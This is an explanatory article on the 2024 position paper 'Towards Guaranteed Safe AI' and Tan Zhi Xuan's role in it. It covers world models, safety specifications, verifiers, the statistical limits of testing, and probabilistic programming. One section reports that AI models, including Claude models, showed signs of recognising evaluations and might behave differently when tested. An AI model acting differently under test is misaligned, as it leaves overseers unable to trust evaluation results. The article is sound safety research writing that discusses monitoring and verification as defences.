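# Tan Zhi Xuan and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024)

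## What is "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", and what was Tan Zhi Xuan's part in it?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is a position paper by seventeen researchers, including David "davidad" Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, who are listed first, and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. It describes a family of approaches to AI safety called guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI. These approaches aim to provide a quantitative guarantee, which outsiders can check, that an AI system will not cause certain harms. Tan Zhi Xuan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2024, is one of the contributing authors. Xuan works on probabilistic programming, a way of expressing uncertain knowledge as code, among other topics. The paper discusses this technique as one way to build what a guarantee needs.

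A guarantee in this sense has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that proves, bounds or estimates how well the system meets the specification under the world model. At its strictest, it produces a proof certificate that other people can audit. Nora Ammann, a co-author, later summarized the scheme in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In Ammann's account, a powerful AI system's outputs go through the three components before they can affect the world, to check that they conform to the specification within certain bounds.

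Ammann contrasts this with current practice, in which developers test a system, look for examples of unsafe behaviour and patch what they find. Nobody can test every input or every setting in which people might later use the system, so testing alone gives no rigorous figure for the remaining risk. Ammann compares AI systems to aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, whose makers have to show that their products are safe. Developers would have to do the same for AI systems above some threshold of capability or risk.

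### Hot water in a nursing home

Suppose a nursing home lets an AI system run its hot water. The system adjusts the boiler every few minutes to save fuel, but it could make the water hot enough to scald a resident. The safety specification might require that the chance of any tap running hotter than 50°C on a given day be at most 1 in 10,000. The world model would cover the boiler, the pipes and valves, the temperature of the mains water and the residents' habits, in enough detail to calculate how hot the taps may get under a proposed schedule of boiler settings. The verifier would then compute an upper limit on the chance of the schedule breaching the specification. If that limit is 1 in 10,000 or lower, the schedule runs. Otherwise an ordinary thermostat takes over at a cautious setting.

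The idea of a verifier comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a program or circuit meets a stated requirement. For example, one line of the boiler's software receives a requested temperature and returns either that temperature or 60 degrees, whichever is lower. A tester could try a thousand requests and find that the result never exceeds 60, but an engineer can prove this for every possible request by considering two cases. If the request is 60 or less, the line returns it unchanged. If the request is above 60, the line returns 60.

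It does not cover the pipes, however. A valve may stick and the water may scald someone even if every line of code is correct. GS AI would extend verification from the software to the software's effects, so each guarantee holds only relative to a world model. If the model's builders forgot that valves stick, the proof can be flawless and a resident can still be burned. Much therefore depends on how the model represents what its builders do not know.

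### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty

The builders can put odds on some of what they don't know. The number of residents who shower between seven and eight in the morning changes from day to day, but years of meter readings may show how often each number occurs. This is Bayesian uncertainty, in which the modeller assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on data.

Now suppose one mixing valve is old. With a worn valve the daily chance of a breach is 1 in 1,000, and with a sound valve it is 1 in a million. If the inspection records support a 1 per cent probability that the valve is worn, the overall chance is

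0.01 × (1/1,000) + 0.99 × (1/1,000,000) ≈ 11 in a million.

The specification allows 100 in a million, so the schedule passes.

If nobody has ever inspected a valve of that make, the figure of 1 per cent is a guess. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Where it applies, nobody can defend any single probability, so the modeller works with a set of possible distributions, and the verifier has to allow for the worst one. If the set includes every probability of wear from 0 to 100 per cent, the bound becomes 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high, and the schedule fails. If an engineer can vouch that the probability of wear is no higher than 5 per cent, the worst case drops to about 51 in a million and the schedule passes again. Widening the set can rule out schedules that would in fact have been harmless.

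Ammann draws the same distinction in the vocabulary of formal methods. Probabilistic uncertainty concerns which course events will take, while non-determinism concerns which probability distribution governs those courses. A model that handles both can be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour of the real system and may include others. Ammann also uses a temperature example, in which a model that predicts only "less than 50" can be accurate without being exact, and accuracy matters more for a safety guarantee. In the nursing home, a model that allows the old valve to malfunction in ways no real valve does would yield a pessimistic limit that one could still trust, whereas a model that omits a real fault could yield a reassuring limit that is wrong.

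### How the paper arose

Four co-authors say they realized their research agendas were alike because of the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Until then they had pursued those agendas separately. Co-authors Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had already published an argument for provably safe systems two months before the summit.

A drafting workshop followed in Berkeley, California, on 19 April 2024. In *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes it as a meeting of leading AI scientists who had "independently converged" on this family of approaches, and says it produced the position paper. The description does not list the participants, so it is unclear from it whether Xuan attended.

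Three weeks later, on 10 May, Skalse submitted the first version to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. The second version went up on 17 May. arXiv lists both files at 1,679 kilobytes, which suggests that little changed. Another revision followed in July 2024. Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who coordinated the project, also presented the framework in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

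The July text lists the authors' roles. Two led the drafting, six more are core authors, and the remaining nine, including Xuan, are contributing authors. The list does not attribute specific passages to contributing authors. On a paper with this many names, a contributing author could have written several paragraphs, commented on a draft, or had a few conversations that changed the argument.

Xuan's co-authorship doesn't show what they think of each claim in the paper, or of the arguments that co-authors have made since. Ammann's reply to the critics includes a notice that it does not represent the views of everyone who co-wrote the paper.

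### Who Xuan is

Tan Zhi Xuan explains on a personal page that Tan is the surname and Zhi Xuan the given name, and that they usually go by Xuan. Their publications appear under "Tan Zhi-Xuan", so a citation in the usual academic style reads "Zhi-Xuan" followed by the year, and a reader searching under T may miss it.

When the paper came out, Xuan was at MIT, in the Probabilistic Computing Project and the Computational Cognitive Science lab. Their advisers were Vikash Mansinghka, who works on probabilistic programming, and Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who is also one of the paper's seventeen authors. Xuan describes research from those years that combines Bayesian modelling, AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) and cognitive science. Much of it concerns how a machine could infer people's goals and norms from their actions. Xuan also built software for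 probabilistic programming and planning, with the stated hope of "more auditable AI systems with stronger algorithmic guarantees", an aim close to the paper's.

In August 2025 Xuan became an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore, where they run the Cooperative Intelligence & Systems lab. They also hold a joint appointment at the Institute of High Performance Computing, part of Singapore's public research agency, A*STAR. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* lists both affiliations for a seminar Xuan led in January 2026.

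### Did Xuan write the passages on probabilistic programming?

It would be natural to suppose so, since the paper covers probabilistic programs in its discussion of world models and returns to them later, and Xuan was writing a doctorate in a group that specialises in them. A probabilistic program makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over possible situations. In the nursing home, such a program might randomly choose the number of people showering, the temperature of the mains and the state of each valve, then compute the temperature at every tap. Running it many times estimates how often things go wrong.

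The paper's passage on probabilistic programming cites a 2023 article by Alexander Lew and colleagues, including Xuan, on sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a method that approximates Bayesian updating with many weighted samples, revised as each observation arrives. A contributing author who suggests a paragraph will often suggest its references too, so the citation is some evidence that Xuan contributed to this passage.

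It counts for less because others could also have supplied the reference. The publication list in Xuan's A*STAR profile gives seven authors for the SMC article, with Xuan third, Russell sixth and Mansinghka last. Russell also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and could have supplied the reference just as easily. Mansinghka is not an author of the position paper, but the authors thank him for feedback on it, and he would also have known the article.

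Several of the co-authors could also have written about probabilistic programming without Xuan's help. Russell helped design BLOG, a language for probabilistic models from 2005. Tenenbaum helped create Church, an influential probabilistic programming language from 2008, and Sanjit Seshia helped create Scenic, which engineers use to describe random traffic scenes for testing self-driving cars. Besides Xuan, at least four people among the authors or close to them knew the subject well, so the citation doesn't show who wrote the passage.

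Xuan has other ties to this line of work. Xuan has an advisory role at PIBBSS, a non-profit that supports research on AI alignment and was Ammann's affiliation on the paper. From 2022 to 2024, Xuan was also a mentor in its summer fellowship, where the topics included safety guarantees for agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Xuan worked with Agustín Martinez Suñé, one of the fellows, and both later spoke in a monthly seminar series named after the paper's proposal, according to the list in *Speaker recommendations for the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars*. Bengio and Omohundro had spoken there before them. These ties make it easy to see why the organisers of a paper on safety guarantees would have wanted Xuan on it, but they don't show which parts of the text Xuan worked on.

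Xuan is best placed to settle the matter but has made no known public statement about it. Xuan's seminar on 10 July 2025 would have been an obvious occasion for one. The organiser's announcement, *GSAI Seminar July 2025* (Lummis, 2025), includes an abstract about inverse planning, which means inferring a person's goals by asking which goals would have led a planner to act as the person did. It also lists three papers that Xuan chose as background reading. Neither the abstract nor the reading list mentions *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, although the seminar series exists to discuss the paper's subject.

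The summer 2024 news items on Xuan's page also leave out *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, though they include a webinar on pluralism in AI alignment, several talks and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a position paper that Xuan and three colleagues had spent two years on. The paper is also missing from the twelve publications in the A*STAR profile, but that omission is weaker evidence because all twelve appeared in journals or conference proceedings, and a preprint would be out of place among them. Still, someone who had drafted a substantial part of a widely discussed paper might be expected to mention it somewhere, so these omissions fit a modest contribution slightly better than a large one.

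Xuan may have written some or all of the material on probabilistic programming, or may only have commented on it. The paper lists Xuan as a contributing author, and the evidence supports no more specific description. The passages on uncertainty and probabilistic programming are therefore best credited to all seventeen authors jointly.

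## What does the paper claim, and what counts as a guarantee?

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" makes the central claim that tests alone cannot justify trusting an AI system whose failure could be catastrophic, but that a guarantee derived from an explicit model might. It argues that testers miss failures, conditions change after release, and a system may behave differently during testing.

### What a clean test record shows

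*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* illustrates the limits of testing with a million miles of failure-free driving. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as about three per million miles, so it does not show that the car fails less than once in a million miles. Suppose every mile carries the same small chance p of a failure, independently of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 to find the highest p consistent with a clean record at that confidence level. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p the left side is close to −np, so p is about 3/n.

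A million miles without a failure therefore supports an upper limit of 3 failures per million miles. A limit of 1 per million would have only 63 per cent confidence, because a car that failed at that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

The cap is far too loose for fatal crashes. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the cap of 3 per million miles is about 275 times that rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testers would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, to measure the death rate to within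 20 per cent.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since come close to the first of those distances. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 3 instead of 58. This is strong evidence about a fairly common harm, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The evidence also came from carrying passengers, so it could not have justified the decision to start carrying them. Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case, a structured argument from several kinds of evidence. The mileage also pools many versions of the software, whereas the arithmetic above assumes that the car stays the same.

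### When tests and use differ

The 3/n rule also assumes that future miles will resemble the test miles. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes cases where a dangerous condition has probability at most ε in testing but at least δ in use, with δ much larger. One example is a self-driving car in snow. Suppose that snow covered the road for only 10 of the million test miles. Even if the car had no failures in those 10 miles, it could still fail about once every four miles in snow, at 95 per cent confidence, and the other 999,990 miles do nothing to improve that figure. Waymo's record has this gap too, since its cities get no appreciable snow.

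Ammann adds on The Cognitive Revolution that a powerful AI system may itself change the conditions it operates in. If many people use it, they adapt their work and habits to it, and the system then operates in a world that no tester could have sampled.

The remaining worry is that a system may recognise when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models. Signs consistent with recognising an evaluation appeared in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, in 16 per cent of cases in a test of destructive coding, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. A good result is harder to interpret when the system may have recognised the test, although recognising it does not necessarily make the system behave better.

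Better tests can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute asked models to tell real coding sessions from its own imitations of ordinary ones, and they did little better than chance. But when prompted to look, the two Claude models could pick out the institute's tests for sabotage of safety research, where disguise matters most. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) instead replays the openings of past conversations and has the new model write the next reply. This is hardest when the model uses outside tools, because the testers may have to reconstruct files or websites that have since changed.

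These methods weaken the argument that tests are unrepresentative, at least for situations that have already occurred. They don't address the statistical argument about rare failures, which is the stronger part of the paper's case.

### The definition

Definition 3.1 sets three criteria, one for each component: the world model and the safety specification must both be mathematical, and the verifier's assurance must be quantitative. Appendix B makes this more exact in Definition B.1, which one can write with four symbols:

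- π is the policy, the rule by which the AI system chooses its outputs.
- M is the world model. Given the system's outputs, it returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen.
- S is the safety specification. It gives each pair of policy and model a score S(π, M) between 0 and 1.
- V is the verifier. It computes S(π, M) or estimates it.

M returns a set of distributions because of Knightian uncertainty. In the nursing home, S could be the lowest probability, across the set, that no tap exceeds 50°C on a given day. Given the engineer's assurance about the old valve, the worst case is 51 breaches in a million. That gives a score of 0.999949, just above the 0.9999 the home requires.

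Ammann compares this with what civil engineers can now say about a bridge, for example that it has less than a one in a million chance of collapsing in the next ten years if nobody loads it with more than three tons. In GS AI, conditions like this load limit are part of M, where critics can find them and object to them.

The definition is permissive because it sets no minimum score and accepts a verifier that only estimates the score. One system could satisfy it with a proof and another with a rough simulation, so the paper's three scales of rigour are the main way to tell strong guarantees from weak ones.

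### Three scales of rigour

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At level 1 the developers train a simulator, but nobody can trace how it reaches its predictions. The decisive step is level 3, where the model consists of explicit causes and probabilities, all audited by human experts. A plumber could read such a model of the nursing home and notice that it assumes the valves never stick. Level 4 adds a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. At level 5 the guarantee has to hold in every possible world, so it no longer depends on a particular model.

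Specifications range from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. The most important step between them is from a learned sense of what is acceptable, which nobody can inspect, to an explicit statement that people can read and dispute. Many useful guarantees need nothing close to level 7. For example, "No tap above 50°C" is completely explicit, though it covers very little of what the residents care about.

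Verifiers are ranked from level 0 to level 10. The lower levels consist of tests, from a handful of chosen inputs to automated searches for failures. Higher levels use methods that estimate the probability of a breach under the world model, and the top levels use formal proofs. For strong guarantees, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for level 8 or above, where methods have a known limit on their error after a finite amount of computation. Below level 8, an estimate may be certain to approach the right answer if the computer runs forever, but nobody can say how far off it is when the computation stops.

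In the nursing home example, suppose the true daily chance of a breach under the model is 51 in a million. An engineer who simulates 10,000 days has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no breach and might report a risk of zero. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 days without a breach support only an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which is too loose for the specification. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 days without a breach.

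Simulated days take only computing time, which is a large advantage over driving miles on a road. But running a billion of them cannot expose a fault that the model leaves out. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is still about a simulator no one understands, so a high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another.

### How errors in the world model add up

Even with a perfect verifier, the world model could be wrong. If the model has a probability ε of failing at each step, the paper gives the chance that it holds for n steps as (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001, that chance is about 0.90 over 1,000 steps and 0.37 over 10,000. A boiler system that acts every five minutes would take 1,000 steps in about three and a half days and 10,000 in about five weeks. To keep the chance at 0.99 for five weeks, ε would have to be about one in a million.

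The formula is pessimistic in one respect, since it treats any error as a complete loss of assurance, and many errors would hurt nobody. It also assumes that ε is known, but engineers would have to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. By the 3/n rule, they would need 30,000 steps without an error to support ε = 0.0001, or about 104 days of boiler readings. GS AI therefore still depends on observation, but engineers can check a prediction every five minutes, whereas scalds should be rare, so they can learn that a model is poor long before anyone gets hurt.

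This is the reasoning behind short deployment periods, which help if engineers use each break to compare the model with fresh data, correct it and verify the system again. Without that work, cutting 10,000 steps into ten periods of 1,000 achieves nothing, because ten periods at about 0.90 multiply to the same 0.37.

Runtime monitoring applies the same check continuously. Software compares the readings with the model's predictions, and if they differ too much, it hands control to a backup that performs worse but is easier to trust, such as the nursing home's thermostat. Ammann notes that the co-authors differ in how much importance they give this layer. Monitoring works best against errors that appear gradually, because the backup takes over too late if the first sign of an error is scalding water at a tap.

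### A self-driving car

Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, described how the scheme would apply to a self-driving car, and Goldhaber agreed that it was a good illustration. A neural network that nobody can interpret takes in camera images and proposes an action, such as accelerating while turning the wheel slightly. The world model represents what each nearby object is and how it is moving, and predicts its motion with Newton's laws. The specification rules out collisions and limits how sharply the car may accelerate. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the proposed action would meet the specification. The car carries out the action if it passes, and otherwise slows down or pulls over.

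One forward run would rank low on the verifier scale because it covers only one way events could unfold. A stronger verifier would cover all of them at once. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It covers 5 metres before braking and 10 more before it stops. If the nearest place where a pedestrian could step out is more than 15 metres ahead, the car can stop in time whatever the pedestrian does, so the proof doesn't depend on predicting human behaviour. On an icy road that halves the braking, the car needs 25 metres. The proof for 15 metres is still valid for a dry road, but it doesn't guarantee that the car can stop in time on ice.

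The specification is harder to write than it looks because even simple rules have exceptions. Goldhaber points out that a car should almost never cross a double yellow line, but should do so to avoid a person in the road. Someone has to decide on each exception and write it into the specification. Goldhaber also believes that the leading self-driving companies already use versions of this method, which suggests that it is practical where most of the world model comes from physics. This is weaker evidence that the method would work in domains such as medicine, where, as Labenz remarked, much of the mechanism is still unknown.

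### Claimed benefits and stated limits

The authors also expect social benefits, including public oversight. A legislature or regulator can debate a specification and a risk threshold, and Ammann prefers this to having a single research team decide that its system is probably safe enough. However, few citizens could read a mathematical specification, so this benefit depends on translating it into plain language.

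Another advantage is that parties with little trust in each other could make agreements about AI. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and it doesn't require trusting whoever found it. Two rival states could each run their own checker on the same proof certificate. They would still have to agree on the world model, and each would need some way to confirm that the other was running the verified system.

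"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that developers could spread the costs over many systems. A good model of a power grid would be expensive to build, but every AI system that helped run the grid could use it. This seems the most secure of the three claims, although an error in a shared model would affect every guarantee based on it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" groups several research programmes under one description and proposes extending them to much more capable AI. It claims no novelty for the basic architecture, as engineers in other safety-critical fields were already combining models, requirements and verification. It calls for a portfolio of methods and does not present GS AI as a replacement for all others. Goldhaber argues that developers should move beyond evaluations, but also describes evaluations as very valuable and welcomes the current effort to improve them.

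## What does probabilistic modelling add to the proposal?

A safety guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it depends on. Probabilistic modelling offers a way to build world models that people can read and correct with data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that engineers can write world models as probabilistic programs, language models can draft such programs, and Bayesian inference can compare rival programs against the evidence.

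### Programs as world models

For the old valve in the nursing home, a probabilistic program needs only three lines:

```
worn   = true with probability 0.01
chance = 0.001 if worn, otherwise 0.000001
breach = true with probability chance
```

Each run of the program produces one possible day. A plumber who thinks valves of this make wear out faster can point to the first line and ask for a different number. Nobody could find where to make that change in a neural network trained on the same records. A program can also include ordinary code, such as the equations of heat flow, and learned parts, such as a network that predicts how many residents will shower.

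Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemics. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, writing models by hand should give the clearest view of their assumptions and of where those assumptions apply. But handwritten models of the world economy, an ecosystem or an AI system's users may never be accurate enough. Language models could write these models as programs instead. The programs may be readable, since language models learn from code written by people, but the main challenge would be predictive accuracy. For example, a program could describe a valve in clear code but leave out the limescale that can block it.

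The third use addresses a common problem, which is that many learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. A Bayesian learner keeps many candidate programs and reweights them as data arrive. There are usually far too many candidates to do this exactly. One approximation trains a neural network to sample programs in proportion to their probability, and another uses SMC. The two can be combined, with the network proposing candidates and SMC weighting them. *Sequential Monte Carlo Program Synthesis with Refinement Proposals*, a 2026 workshop talk by Bowers, Barba da Costa and colleagues including Tenenbaum and Mansinghka, applies SMC to writing programs.

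### SMC step by step

Suppose a temperature sensor on one of the taps is either healthy, with 1 per cent of its readings wrong, or faulty, with 20 per cent wrong. At first the two are equally likely. A caretaker compares ten readings with a trusted thermometer and finds two errors. An SMC program with 1,000 samples would proceed as follows:

1. **Sample.** It draws 1,000 imaginary sensors, about 500 healthy and 500 faulty.
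2. **Weight.** It multiplies each sensor's weight by the probability of the first reading. For an error this is 0.01 if the sensor is healthy and 0.20 if it is faulty. For a correct reading it is 0.99 or 0.80.
3. **Resample.** It draws 1,000 sensors from the current ones in proportion to their weights, resets the weights and goes on to the next reading.

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018) compares the third step to natural selection. Samples that explain the data well leave many copies, and poor ones die out.

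In this small case one can also compute the exact answer:

- Faulty: 0.20² × 0.80⁸ ≈ 0.00671
- Healthy: 0.01² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.0000923
- Probability of a fault: 0.00671 / (0.00671 + 0.0000923) ≈ 0.986

SMC is useful when there are too many hypotheses to list. Twenty sensors, each healthy or faulty, give more than a million combinations. Guessing all twenty at once and then checking would rarely work, because good guesses become exponentially rarer as the number of random choices grows. SMC makes the choices a few at a time and drops bad guesses early.

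Dropping guesses early can eliminate a hypothesis that later readings would support. If both errors come first, the odds are 400 to 1 in favour of a fault, and only two or three of the 1,000 samples will be healthy on average. In roughly one run in twelve, no healthy samples survive, and later correct readings cannot bring the healthy hypothesis back. Good SMC algorithms therefore include a step that reintroduces discarded hypotheses.

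### When neither hypothesis is true

Now suppose the sensor works perfectly up to 50°C and always reads too low above that, and two of the caretaker's ten checks happened to be on hotter water. Both hypotheses are false, but the calculation still gives a 98.6 per cent probability that the sensor is faulty and makes random errors, because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other. More data would make the mistake worse, with twenty errors in a hundred readings raising the odds to more than a billion billion to one.

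Suppose an alarm takes five readings and sounds if any of them shows scalding water. If each reading had an independent 0.2 probability of missing the danger, all five would miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, but in reality all five miss it every time.

Checking against a set of models can guard against this, provided that the set includes the right kinds of model. If it includes sensors whose errors depend on temperature, the worst case is an alarm that never sounds, and the engineers learn that they need a second kind of sensor. But if they only widen the error rate to anything between 0 and 30 per cent and still treat errors as independent, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.3⁵, or about 24 in 10,000, and the check misses the real fault. The data contain a clue, since random errors would fall on exactly the two hot readings only once in 45 times, but somebody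 has to think of looking for that pattern.

### SMC as a verifier

Engineers could also use SMC to verify a system by estimating how often it would breach the specification under the world model. The estimate converges to the true rate as the number of samples grows without limit, but this kind of verification reaches only level 6 on the verifier scale, two levels short of a strong guarantee.

Engineers can calculate a limit on the error of plain simulation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, about 18,450 runs are enough to put an estimated probability within one percentage point of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. The nursing home would need far more precision than that. The inequality does not apply directly to SMC, whose samples are not independent because resampling copies the successful ones. Mathematicians have proved finite-sample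 bounds for some SMC algorithms, but only under conditions that engineers would have to check for each model.

### Would an ensemble of neural networks do as well?

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead drafters, argued with a sceptic online about whether the Bayesian part of the proposal adds anything. Skalse pointed to neural networks that had learned the wrong pattern. One that was supposed to distinguish types of tank learned to tell night from day, and another that was supposed to collect coins learned to move to the right. In each case several patterns fitted the training data, and the network gave too much weight to one of them. A learner that kept all the plausible patterns could detect when their predictions differed.

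The sceptic doubted that this would work better than an ensemble of several networks trained separately. If the Bayesian method starts from the same prior assumptions as ordinary training, most of the networks it samples will share the same false pattern. Somebody with a better prior can steer ordinary training towards it. A system that must satisfy a million different models may also never be able to act.

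Skalse agreed that with such a prior the Bayesian method would be much like a large ensemble. It might still need less computation or make proofs easier, but Skalse called these benefits speculative until there was a concrete algorithm to analyse. Skalse replied to the worry about paralysis by saying that models' predictions can differ on most things and still match on what matters. For example, we can be almost certain that a randomly chosen building has a door without being able to guess its floor plan.

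The sceptic had the stronger case on neural networks. Probabilistic programs differ because people can read and edit the prior, although much of the benefit then comes from readability. Bayesian inference itself adds a weight for every hypothesis, and some bounds on harm depend on those weights.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive bounds of this kind. They imagine a committee whose members hold rival theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote could overlook a danger that only the correct member foresees. Always deferring to the most pessimistic member would be safe, but one crank could then block everything. Their rule multiplies each theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts. The theory with the largest product then sets the limit. With three invented theories, the calculation looks like this:

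| Theory | Probability of theory | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Theory C sets the limit at 0.5, so the guardrail blocks the action, even though the average risk across the theories is only about 0.005. If new data reduce C's probability to 0.0001, its product falls to 0.00005. Theory B then sets the limit, which drops to 0.001.

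Bengio and colleagues prove that, for independent observations from an unchanging source, the true risk stays at or below this limit after enough data. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough. It also requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero. Otherwise the learner settles on the theories statistically closest to the truth, and the sensor example shows how dangerous the closest theory can be. The "oracle" in the title would supply accurate probabilities for all the theories, but computing them exactly is usually intractable. The bounds explain how to use such probabilities, and most of the remaining work is obtaining them.

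### Xuan's research

Much of Xuan's research aims to make this sort of inference better and faster. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos et al., 2023), which Xuan co-wrote, automates a laborious part of SMC. A programmer can greatly reduce the number of samples needed by writing a clever rule for proposing new ones, but must then derive a matching formula for the weights, where a mistake can distort the results without warning. With SMCP3, the programmer writes the rule as a probabilistic program and the software works out the weights. In applications to 3D object tracking, state-space modelling and data clustering, the method could produce better estimates with less computation. CHAI's *SMCP3* (2023), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, links this to safety, since an assistant with a sound measure of its uncertainty about what someone wants can act cautiously or ask a question.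 SMCP3 improves that measure but does not guarantee that the assistant will act cautiously.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) uses SMC to infer people's goals. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model a person as a planner who looks a limited number of steps ahead, acts, and then plans again. Each sample consists of a possible goal and a partial plan. After each new action, SIPS extends the plans that have run out, reweights the samples and sometimes brings back goals it had dropped. Because the model allows for poor planning, SIPS can infer someone's goal even when they fail to reach it.

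The researchers tested SIPS on four simulated tasks against an older Bayesian method that computes a full policy for every goal in advance. They measured how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the actions. In a maze with three possible goals, SIPS did so 74 per cent of the time and the older method 33 per cent, no better than guessing. In a computer-security task with 20 goals, the figures were 87 and 5 per cent. SIPS was also faster in the maze, taking 0.86 seconds per step while the older method took 154. In the smallest task, a taxi on a grid, the older method could finish its calculations and ranked the true goal first 92 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for SIPS.

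They also tested what happens when the assumed planner is wrong. On action sequences from five volunteers, SIPS still ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a word-building game. But when simulated players of the word game planned with a cruder rule than SIPS assumed, its accuracy fell from 87 to 43 per cent. Part of the drop is because random behaviour is hard to interpret by any method. Still, a safety case could not rest on an inference this sensitive to how people plan.

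SIPS also needs a list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) relaxes this requirement by using a player's actions to suggest goals. For example, when a player puts the letter i on top of n, the program considers the word "pink". In the July 2025 seminar, *Engineering Rational Cooperative AI via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, Xuan reported that SIPS could infer goals faster than real time in settings with hundreds of possible goals. That would remove a practical obstacle, but the claim is only about speed and scale.

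In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) infer a person's plan from both words and actions, using a method called cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS). They assume that the person has a joint plan in mind and mentions only part of it. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each possible plan, and Bayesian inference combines these estimates with evidence from the person's actions. If someone asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, their earlier actions can show which one they mean.

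In 30 maze problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human raters and 0.29 for GPT-4V. GPT-4V was a leading model at the time, but its result is little evidence about the models of 2026. Ninety-seven per cent of the forms of help CLIPS chose were among the best available. The researchers listed every hypothesis in these experiments, so they did not need SMC, which they suggest for larger problems.

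CLIPS then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the possible goals. When a player asks for a red door to be opened and there are two, it opens the one that leads to both of the most likely gems. This is reasonably cautious, but minimising an average can also mean accepting a small chance of serious harm for a little convenience, which a safety specification would forbid. CLIPS also can't ask what the player meant, although the researchers hope to add this.

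The fourth project concerns social rules. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, placed a learner among three experienced agents in a simulated orchard with a river that needed cleaning. The learner watched for behaviour that selfish motives could not explain, such as leaving apples uneaten, and updated its belief in each of 68 possible norms. When five norms were in force, it had accepted 83 per cent of them after 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps.

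However, only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real, or four out of about 13. For example, some learners wrongly concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, because regular cleaning meant that nobody had to move then. An assistant with too many prohibitions may just be less useful. The missing 17 per cent of real norms matter more for safety, since one of them could be the rule that prevents an injury.

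All four projects improve inference, and none provides a safety guarantee. They could supply parts of a world model or suggest a specification, but a verifier would still have to check the resulting system.

### Modelling people

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable may be out of reach. The world model can instead list a set of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier checks every one. Inverse planning, by contrast, assigns probabilities to people's goals and predicts their actions from those.

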